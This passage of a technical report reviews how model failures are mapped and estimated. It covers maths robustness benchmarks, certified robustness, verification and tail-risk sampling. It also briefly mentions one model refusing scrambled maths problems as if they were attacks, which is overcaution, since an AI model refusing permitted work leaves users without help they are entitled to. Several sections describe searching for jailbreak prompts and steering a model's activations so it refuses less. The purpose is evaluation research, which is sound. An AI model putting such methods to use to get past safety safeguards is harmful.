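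Some of the rejected clauses do affect the answer. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, so a model is right to adjust the total. Counting that adjustment as an error produces a false failure, as with the house numbers that no longer showed a 5.

Other rejections are less convincing. GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause about what an item cost last month, which a careful reader would probably ignore. If the auditor makes mistakes on the same clauses as the models under test, rejecting those clauses removes real errors along with false ones. Only human judgements could separate the two, and the post includes none. A drop of a few points could also go undetected in a sample of 117 questions. The post shows that many published failures of this kind may be false, but it doesn't show that current models reliably ignore irrelevant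 information.

Results on other changes to mathematics problems depend heavily on the model. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and rewrote them in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged. Some reverse the words, some mix two problems together, and some write the text up and down the columns of a grid. Each prompt explains the rule, and a short program can recover the original text exactly, so the right answer is unambiguous.

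GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Even a strong model can lose much more accuracy on one text layout than it does on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempted attack. A refusal counts as an error if the map is meant to show where users get the answers they want, but not if it is meant to show where the model can do the mathematics, because a refusal is no evidence that it can't.

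The open-weight models' losses may also be partly due to the test's length limit. A model had to decode and solve each problem within about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes, and Golikov and colleagues counted any unfinished answer as wrong. Few users would write a problem in columns, so many of these failures may lie outside the validity domain. In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, they gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial ones were less affected.

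*MathRobust-LV* (2025) also found lower accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic questions for every model tested. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists drops for leading models on altered olympiad-style problems, but these are examples of successful disruptions, so they don't give an error rate.

A model can avoid arithmetic slips by writing a program for a computer to run, but this doesn't necessarily make it more robust. When Długosz and colleagues asked for programs, the effect of large numbers disappeared. Yet in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that relied on written programs was the least robust to new names and numbers. The paper's explanation is that a model that misreads the problem writes the wrong program, which the computer then runs exactly as written.

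### Severity levels for text

Most of these tests compare an original with one altered version, so they do not show how much change a model tolerates. Golsefid built something closer to the graded corruptions of ImageNet-C. Starting from the same 100 problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues, the study altered each one in seven ways at five levels. Six of the changes should leave the answer alone:

- rewording
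- spelling errors and other noise
- changes of layout
- irrelevant sentences
- longer background text
- instructions that conflict with the task

The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the problem. Its five levels are kinds of unanswerable question, such as one with missing information or an impossible premise, not degrees of severity.

Software generates the altered problems and filters them. For most of the changes, one check tests whether the original still follows from the new text, and a language model judges whether the new text keeps the original meaning. Because a generator may not produce the requested severity, Golsefid measures each result and classifies it by the level it reached. This process left 4,473 tests.

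For each kind of change, the study reports a collapse point, which is the lowest level k at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems:

CP = min { k : acc(k) < 0.8 · acc(0) }.

The collapse point depends on a model's starting accuracy, whereas the reliable region uses a fixed bound on the error rate. A model that starts at 95% collapses when it falls below 76%, and one that starts at 50% collapses only below 40%. A model could err on 23% of questions at every level without reaching its collapse point. The collapse point therefore measures how well a model maintains its starting accuracy, not whether it is accurate enough to use.

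The four models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open-weight phi4-mini. The stronger ones handled rewording, noise and changes in layout well. GPT-4o-mini failed when the problem included extra context, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. All four performed far worse when instructions conflicted, and all four tended to calculate an answer to questions with an impossible premise. They were much better at identifying missing information.

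If the tests were spread evenly over the seven changes and five levels, each combination would get about 128. At an accuracy near 76%, the margin of error would then be about seven percentage points either way, so chance alone could easily move a collapse point by a level.

Together, the studies suggest that changing names and numbers no longer causes the best models to make many more errors, but the 2025 models that Golsefid tested still failed on contradictory or impossible requests. The newest models in any of these experiments date from early 2026. Nearly all the evidence concerns mathematics, where the oracle is easy to build.

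### A grid of harmful replies

A developer may also want to know which kinds of prompt make a model give harmful replies. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses MAP-Elites, the grid search described above, to produce feature maps of these prompts. One axis is how indirectly the prompt makes its request, and the other is how much authority the prompt's writer claims. Each axis runs from 0 to 1 in 25 intervals, giving 625 cells.

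The search began with 100 prompts, ran for 15,000 rounds on each model and kept the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. Two other language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the replies for ten categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. The score, from 0 to 1, is the highest value in any category, and Munshi and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as a failure.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
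|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 394 (63.04%) | 227 (36.32%) | 452 (72.32%) |
| Cells above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Munshi and colleagues interpret these maps as showing that Llama-3-8B fails almost everywhere, that GPT-OSS-20B fails in scattered patches, and that no prompt pushes GPT-5-Mini's score above a fixed limit. The last two interpretations need more caution, but the first is well supported because four other search methods, including random prompts, also reached a score of 1.00 on Llama-3-8B.

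Many of the blank cells on the GPT-OSS-20B map result from the search method. PAIR, an older method in which one language model refines attacks on another, filled 395 cells of the same grid (63.20%), so it must have filled at least 168 that MAP-Elites left blank. MAP-Elites covered much less of the grid but found failures in 146 cells, compared with 73 for PAIR.

Blank cells are also hard to attribute to the model because the axes describe only the prompt. A prompt that fills a cell on the GPT-5-Mini map should fall in the same cell when a tester sends it to GPT-OSS-20B, so the tester could fill most of the second map by reusing prompts from the first. Some cells may also stay blank because every reply there was harmless. This could happen if the program discards prompts that score below 0.05, the minimum score for empty cells in the settings.

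The counts are uncertain. Munshi and colleagues ran shorter searches on five other models, three times each. For Mistral Large 3, the average was 146 cells above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 77. Their comparison of methods also contains an impossible entry. For an attack called GCG on Llama-3-8B, it lists 45 filled cells (7.20% of the grid) but 173 cells with failures.

### The score of exactly 0.50

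On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites, the two other search methods tried, and random prompts all had the same highest score, 0.50. Methods of such different strength would not normally peak at the same value. GCG also peaked at exactly 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B, although other methods reached 1.00 on that model. The way the judges' answers are combined may explain these matching scores.

Each judge gives a verdict, safe or unsafe, and a confidence. The score appears to give half its weight to the verdicts and half to the average confidence. Suppose that both judges call a reply safe and report full confidence in that verdict. If the program reads the confidence as a probability of harm, the score is

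0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.

If this explanation is right, GPT-5-Mini refused properly and the scores on its map should be close to zero. But a reply also scores 0.50 when one judge is certain that it is harmful and the other is certain that it is safe, because the share of "unsafe" verdicts and the average confidence in harm are then both 0.5. In that case, GPT-5-Mini would be less safe than the map suggests. Reading a few dozen of its replies would probably show which explanation is right.

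The zero-failure result also depends on the threshold, because the scores are clustered just below it, with a mean of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.45, most of the GPT-5-Mini map would probably count as failures, even though the replies would be the same.

### Errors in the axes and the judges

GPT-5-Mini, one of the three models under test, placed each prompt on the grid and also wrote many of the altered prompts. If it scored indirectness or authority inconsistently, some prompts ended up in the wrong cells.

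All three maps show narrow bands at particular levels of claimed authority where the harm score changes abruptly. Munshi and colleagues infer that the models recognise authority in steps, but rounding could also produce these bands. A language model asked for a number between 0 and 1 may tend to give values such as 0.35 or 0.40. The grid's intervals are 0.04 wide, and four of them, including 0.36 to just under 0.40 and 0.56 to just under 0.60, contain no multiple of 0.05. A scorer that always rounded to the nearest 0.05 would leave these rows empty on every map. The reported bands for Llama-3-8B lie near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of the four intervals. A histogram of the scores would show whether rounding caused the bands.

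Changing the judge also changes the map. When Munshi and colleagues replaced the two judges with a standard toxic-language classifier, the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier tends to miss harmful information given in a neutral, technical tone.

Judges can disagree even on a narrow question. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, Opus 4.6 also checked whether the added clauses were irrelevant, and it accepted 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The post reports their agreement as κ = 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If κ refers to the choice between accepting and rejecting a clause, the two models agreed on about 73% of clauses, compared with 61% expected by chance. Even when the two models agree, both may be making the same mistake.

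A guided search makes judging errors worse because it keeps the highest score it finds. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judges wrongly flag 2% of its replies. Spreading 15,000 queries evenly over 625 cells gives 24 per cell, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a cell is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%.

The finished map would show failures in more than a third of its cells, even though the judges were right 98% of the time. An ordinary error rate calculated from the same judges' verdicts would be off by only two percentage points.

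Errors this rare can't explain a map like Llama-3-8B's, where 94% of the filled cells exceed the threshold. They matter more for maps with scattered failures. A tester can remove many of these errors by sending each stored prompt to the model again, having a different judge score the new reply, and asking people to check a sample. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that human validation is needed because their judges are biased.

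## What can be inferred or proved about inputs that were not tested?

Testers can run only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a map is useful mainly for what it implies about the rest. A tester can estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under random noise, or the reverse, because geometry links the two. A certificate can cover every input in a set, including untested ones, but usually only if the set or the model is small.

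### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are about as close to ordinary images as we should expect from models' error rates on noisy images. They start from a model with a flat decision boundary.

Take a clean image x₀ that the model labels correctly, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Assume that the noise doesn't change the right label. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Let d be the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) from x₀ to the nearest image that the model gets wrong.

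With a flat boundary, every point beyond some plane is an error. Noise parallel to the plane makes no difference. The part of the noise that points straight at the plane is itself normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy is an error if this part exceeds d, so

μ = Pr[σZ > d] = Φ(−d/σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z falls below t. Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

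d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.

Suppose the model errs on 1% of copies of x₀ with noise of σ = 0.1, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from x₀, regardless of the number of pixel values, n. The noisy copies typically lie σ√n from x₀, so they are farther away when n is larger. With three values, that distance is 0.17, closer than the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so its noisy copies lie about 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error.

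A distance of 0.23 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each value by about one grey level out of 255, while the noise typically changes each value by about 25 levels. A model can therefore be right on 99% of very noisy images and still be wrong on an image that looks identical to the original.

### How well the formula fits real networks

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so the formula has to be tested by experiment. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in the ordinary way, on images with added noise, or by adversarial training, which uses examples found by PGD. For ImageNet, they tested one Inception v3 network with ordinary training and another trained on images with added noise. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error.

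Most images lay close to the line d = 2.33σ that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained model departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. PGD can miss closer errors, so all these distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

The estimate applies only to the kind of error whose rate went into it, and one of their ImageNet examples shows how this can mislead. At σ = 0.08, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the model would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Either the model did label far more copies "indri" than "miniature poodle",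 or the boundary there is not flat.

Adversarial training and noise training both increased, on average, the noise level σ that a model could tolerate and the distance d to its nearest error. Noise training produced the larger increase in σ, and adversarial training produced the larger increase in d. A tester who ranks models by their accuracy in noise may therefore choose the wrong one for resisting an attacker.

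Adversarial training made one digit classifier resistant to small pixel changes but less accurate than an ordinary classifier on noisy images. With noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary classifier. When "pepper" noise hit a fifth of the pixels, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but not ones large enough to cross the threshold.

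This exception also limits a simple check that Ford and colleagues propose for defences, which is to add noise to the inputs and count errors. They tested several published defences that had scored well because their gradients misled the search, and none improved accuracy in noise, so the check could have exposed these false passes. But the digit classifier would also fail it, although its resistance to small changes is real. A bad result in noise is a reason to attack a defence harder, but it does not prove that the defence is worthless.

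Accuracy in noise predicts accuracy under other corruptions even less well. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 55% accurate and the ordinary one 86%, even though adversarial training had helped with noise and blur. File compression alone can change the result. An ImageNet model trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly at the highest noise severity when the program added the noise in memory. It classified only 10% correctly on the published copies of such images, which were saved as compressed JPEG files, though people can hardly see the difference.

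### A bound that holds for every model

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. It concerns the distance from the noisy copies to the error set, not the distance from the clean image. Again, let μ be the share of noisy copies that are errors. For any error set and any distance r,

Pr[a noisy copy lies within r of an error] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

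Let m be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. If μ is below one half, setting r = m makes the left side equal to one half, so the expression inside Φ can't be above zero. Therefore

m ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right side is the same as in the formula for a flat boundary, so a flat boundary reaches the bound exactly. Among all models with a given error rate in noise, those with a flat boundary keep errors farthest from the typical noisy copy. For any model with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

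The theorem gives no such bound for the clean image. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model is right on everything within 5.71 of the clean image x₀ and wrong on everything farther away. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from x₀, and about 1% of them are beyond 5.71. The typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, not the 0.23 given by the formula for a flat boundary. In the networks tested, errors usually lie near clean images too, but this could fail to hold for another network.

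Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five models by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The results were close to the theoretical limit. They concluded that adversarial training had increased these distances on CIFAR-10 mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. Since PGD can overestimate the distances, the true values may be further below the limit.

The theorem also shows how rare errors must be for noisy images to be safe from small changes. For the median distance to reach 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate in noise can be at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. A test with 1,000 noisy copies is too small to distinguish that rate from one a thousand times higher. A nearby adversarial example doesn't imply a minimum error rate in noise, because the example may lie in one of the low-probability pockets that Szegedy and colleagues described.

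### Randomised smoothing

A similar argument can produce a certificate for a clean image if the user is willing to change the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input.

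Let p_A be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the share for any other label. If p_A is larger than p_B, then g gives the same answer for every change to the input with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In practice, the program sets p_B to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With two labels, the proof is short. Changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share for A is

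Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ),

which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the flat-boundary formula again, with μ = 1 − p_A. Here, though, the flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about f.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph as "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 98.9%. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so R is about 1.15. For scale, a change of length 1 could alter each of a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255.

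The confidence level applies to each image separately. A tester who certifies 1,000 images at 99.9% confidence should expect up to one false certificate. The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the program can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ, because f might still err on a very small share of copies.

For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images as the base classifier and ran certification on 500 test photographs. The table gives the certified accuracy at each radius, using the noise level that did best at that radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

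| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii require more noise, which costs accuracy on ordinary photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of them right.

The guarantee covers g and not f, so a user who certifies g but then runs f alone for speed has no guarantee. The program can also only approximate g, because it estimates the most common label from a sample of noisy copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the program keep abstaining by finding changes that split the noisy copies almost evenly between labels.

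Other kinds of noise give guarantees against other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the argument so that it requires neither Gaussian noise nor continuous inputs.

### Complete verification of a small network

Complete verification requires no sampling. If the computation finishes, it either proves that a network gives the same answer for every input in a given set or finds an input where the answer changes. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied it to networks that predict whether an electricity grid is operating safely. This is a useful case because a conventional simulation can calculate the right answer for any input.

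Their smallest grid has nine connection points, called buses. The network has four inputs: the output of two generators, the output of a wind farm (0 to 300 MW) and one uncertain load (0 to 200 MW). The network classifies an operating point as safe if the grid could lose any one of six power lines without exceeding the limits of its generators or remaining lines. The researchers simulated 10,000 operating points to train and test it, and scaled each input to run from 0 to 1.

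The network has 150 neurons in three layers, each of which computes max(z, 0) from a weighted sum z. This is its only non-linear step, and a switch r that is either 0 or 1 can represent it. If z always lies between −L and U, the neuron's output a has to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U·r and a ≤ z + L·(1 − r).

These conditions force a to equal 0 when the switch r is 0, and z when r is 1. Once every switch is set, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. The switches can be set in 2¹⁵⁰ ways, but optimisation software can rule out huge groups of settings at once.

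The researchers then used the software to find the smallest ε for which some operating point within ε of a reference point receives the other label. An operating point is within ε if none of its input values differs from the corresponding reference value by more than ε. Every operating point closer than this smallest ε is certain to receive the same label as the reference point.

For example, the point where all four inputs are zero is safe. The software proved that a version of the network with 80% of its weights set to zero classifies every point as safe as long as each input stays below 32.7% of its range, which means up to 98 MW of wind and 65 MW of load. Having so many zero weights made the proof 150 to 500 times faster. The proof covers infinitely many operating points, but only about 1% of the four-dimensional input space.

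To check whether "safe" was the right answer, which the proof did not show, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis simulated a very large number of operating points. They found that the truly safe box extends to only 31.7%. More simulations could lower this figure by finding an unsafe point closer to zero, but could not raise it. Together with the proof, this limit guarantees that the network calls at least some unsafe points safe. The version that kept all its weights slightly underestimated the safe box, which is the less dangerous mistake.

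A change of label can also be correct, because a small change in load can make a safe grid unsafe. The researchers therefore simulated each point where the software found a change. When inputs could move by up to 10% of their range, the network had a false change of label near 2.9% of the test points. After the researchers added 1,152 false changes found near training points to the training data and retrained the network, this share fell to 0.9% and ordinary test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The label still changed about as often when inputs could move by more than 1%, but more of the changes were correct.

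The method's computing time grows quickly. On a grid with 162 buses, the network had 17 inputs and 400 neurons. The software had produced no answer after 50 minutes for the version with all its weights, and it succeeded only on the version with 80% of the weights set to zero.

### The largest models and input sets

Verification software has improved considerably since then. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs, and even those needed special training. An annual competition now tracks progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 benchmarks.

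The 2026 benchmarks show a trade-off between network size and input set size. The table gives examples of what the organisers asked the software to decide, whether or not it managed to prove an answer.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Set covered by one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of a photograph |
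| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or turns of about 0.00025° |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | About 70,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Cersyve, control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within the system's limits |

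Only the networks with a handful of inputs have verification tasks that cover a large part of their operating conditions. For images, each task covers a tiny neighbourhood of one picture. Verification is less advanced for language than for images. In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a classifier with 4,000 parameters takes as input. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model.

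Ladner and colleagues also give results for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on each neuron's output. If these limits are too loose to determine whether an image can be certified, it divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It had up to 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images for each network.

| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
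|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A verifier gives both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack gives only an upper bound. True robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network in the table and between 60.3% and 74.6% for its wider version, depending on the undecided images. The wider network could be more robust, but we can't tell until the verifier decides more of those images.

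Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, and two benchmarks exist mainly to catch faulty verifiers. Many verification methods assume the network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round at every step, so an answer very close to a boundary may differ in practice. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its samples and searches suggest that no violation exists. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are test results rather than proofs.

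### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to the specified changes, and ordinary changes can easily be larger. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by 8 levels out of 255 is hard to notice, but it alters all 150,528 pixel values. The change has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12, which is four times the largest radius in the smoothing results above. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers uniform brightening by only a third of one level. In the rotation and brightness grid at the start of this report, we could infer almost nothing about the next cell from such a certificate.

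One remedy is to define the set of inputs by the change that matters. A competition benchmark called "real-world distribution shifts" joins a digit classifier to a generative model that shears images. The verifier must prove that the classifier correctly labels every image the generative model can produce from a given digit within a limited range of settings. Such a proof comes closer to certifying a region of the map, but it covers only images the generative model can produce, and real slanted handwriting may look different.

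A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. Randomised smoothing needs no label, so a user can calculate a radius for any new photograph. If the smoothed classifier labels a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same label for every change within the radius. A large radius shows only that the answer is stable, and checking whether it is correct requires an oracle. Even a label that is correct at the centre of the certified set may be wrong elsewhere in it, as with the power grid's safe box and the certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

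Certified accuracy counts a test image only if the model labels it correctly and a proof shows that no allowed alteration changes that label. Because the test images are a labelled sample, the result also supports a conclusion about new images. CNN-7's certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images has a margin of error of about plus or minus one percentage point. If new images come from the same distribution and each is altered by up to 2/255 per value, in any way that preserves its correct label, the error rate will be at most about 35%, and nobody needs to test the alterations. This limit applies only to that distribution, but the proofs for the original 10,000 images hold regardless.

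## How often will the failures on the map occur in use?

A guided search such as DeepHyperion's concentrates on inputs that are likely to fail, so it does not give the model's failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, a tester also needs the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use.

### Weighting each cell by its use

Suppose a map has m cells. If wᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in cell i, and errᵢ is the error rate on random inputs from that cell, the error rate in use is

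err = w₁ · err₁ + w₂ · err₂ + … + wₘ · errₘ.

For example, take the best and worst cells of the digit grid in the first section. The model erred on 0.8% of upright scans at full brightness and on 31% of scans at 45° and a quarter of full brightness. Suppose that a post office sees only these two kinds, and that 99.9% of its scans are upright and bright. Its error rate is then

0.999 × 0.8% + 0.001 × 31% = 0.83%.

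The worst cell accounts for less than 4% of the errors. Halving its error rate would lower the overall error rate only to 0.81%, while halving the best cell's would lower it to 0.43%.

Now suppose a search runs 1,000 tests, 900 of them in the worst cell. It finds about 280 failures, a rate of 28%, which is 34 times the error rate in use. To correct for this, the tester divides the failures in each cell by the number of tests there, then applies the weights. If the search found 279 failures in the worst cell and one in the best, the cell rates are 31% and 1%, and the estimate is 1.03%. This is fairly close to the true 0.83%, but it depends almost entirely on a single failure, because the search ran few tests in the best cell, which has the largest weight.

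The correction also requires the tests within each cell to be drawn at random. A guided search picks out the worst inputs even within a cell, so the tester has to draw fresh inputs at random from each cell before using the formula.

The weights are often harder to obtain than the cell rates. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, estimate the weights by smoothing an existing dataset, which works only if the dataset is a random sample of what users will submit. They note that developers usually balance training data across categories, so the data may not resemble actual use.

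They demonstrated the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells small enough for each to have a single correct label. Many cells contained no data, so they took the model's most common answer there as the correct one. A model that is consistently wrong in such a cell would therefore appear reliable there. A full grid of this kind is infeasible for images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of two.

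A wrong profile can make the estimate wrong even if every cell rate is exact. If 5% of the post office's scans were dark and tilted, instead of 0.1%, its error rate would be 2.3%. The test results would not reveal the mistake, so the tester has to compare the assumed weights with records of actual use.

### Plain sampling

A tester who can draw inputs directly from the operational profile doesn't need cells or weights. The tester runs the model on n random inputs and counts the failures, but a good model may not fail on any of them.

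Suppose the model fails on each input with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. One failure in n tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and two to 6.3/n.

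Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes three million tests without a failure. Even that failure rate may be too high for a very popular service, because at a billion queries a day, one failure in a million is 1,000 failures a day.

The bound can be badly wrong if the tests are not independent. Suppose a tester checks 50 camera frames from each of 20 simulated drives and finds no errors in the 1,000 frames. If the frames from one drive all succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 20 tests, and the upper bound is about 14%, not 0.3%. Rewording the same few prompts many times causes the same problem.

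Language models add another source of chance, because the same prompt can produce different replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request from the same model, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

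A language model judged these replies, so false alarms could inflate the figures, as they could on the maps of harmful replies. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were very rare, at least on that model's replies. But estimating a very rare failure requires a judge that makes errors even less often than the failure occurs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues build an altered version of the language model that is more likely to give harmful replies. They do this by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. If they draw k replies from the altered model, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the original is

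(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to that reply.

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful reply one time in five, so 500 replies include about 100 harmful ones. If each of these is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, its weight is 0.0005. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the original model instead would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

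In tests on five models, Angell and colleagues found that 1,000 replies from an altered model usually gave about the same estimate of how often harmful replies occur as 10,000 from the original. This supports the method for moderately rare failures. They left out requests that produced no harmful reply in the original model's 10,000, so this comparison did not cover the rarest failures.

The method can also miss a type of harmful reply that the original model produces. If the altered model hardly ever produces that type, most samples will contain no examples of it, and the estimate will usually be too low. The tester also needs access to the model's parameters to alter it in this way.

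Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to study how much a request's wording matters. Another language model wrote 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, with roughly the same meaning. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst rewording. The first estimate is too small to check, but the difference is large enough to show that one wording cannot represent a whole cell of similar requests, so the tester has to sample the wordings that users choose.

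### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a different method because importance sampling tends to work poorly when inputs have many dimensions. Their method, multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score s that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches zero when the model fails. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, the probability of failure is

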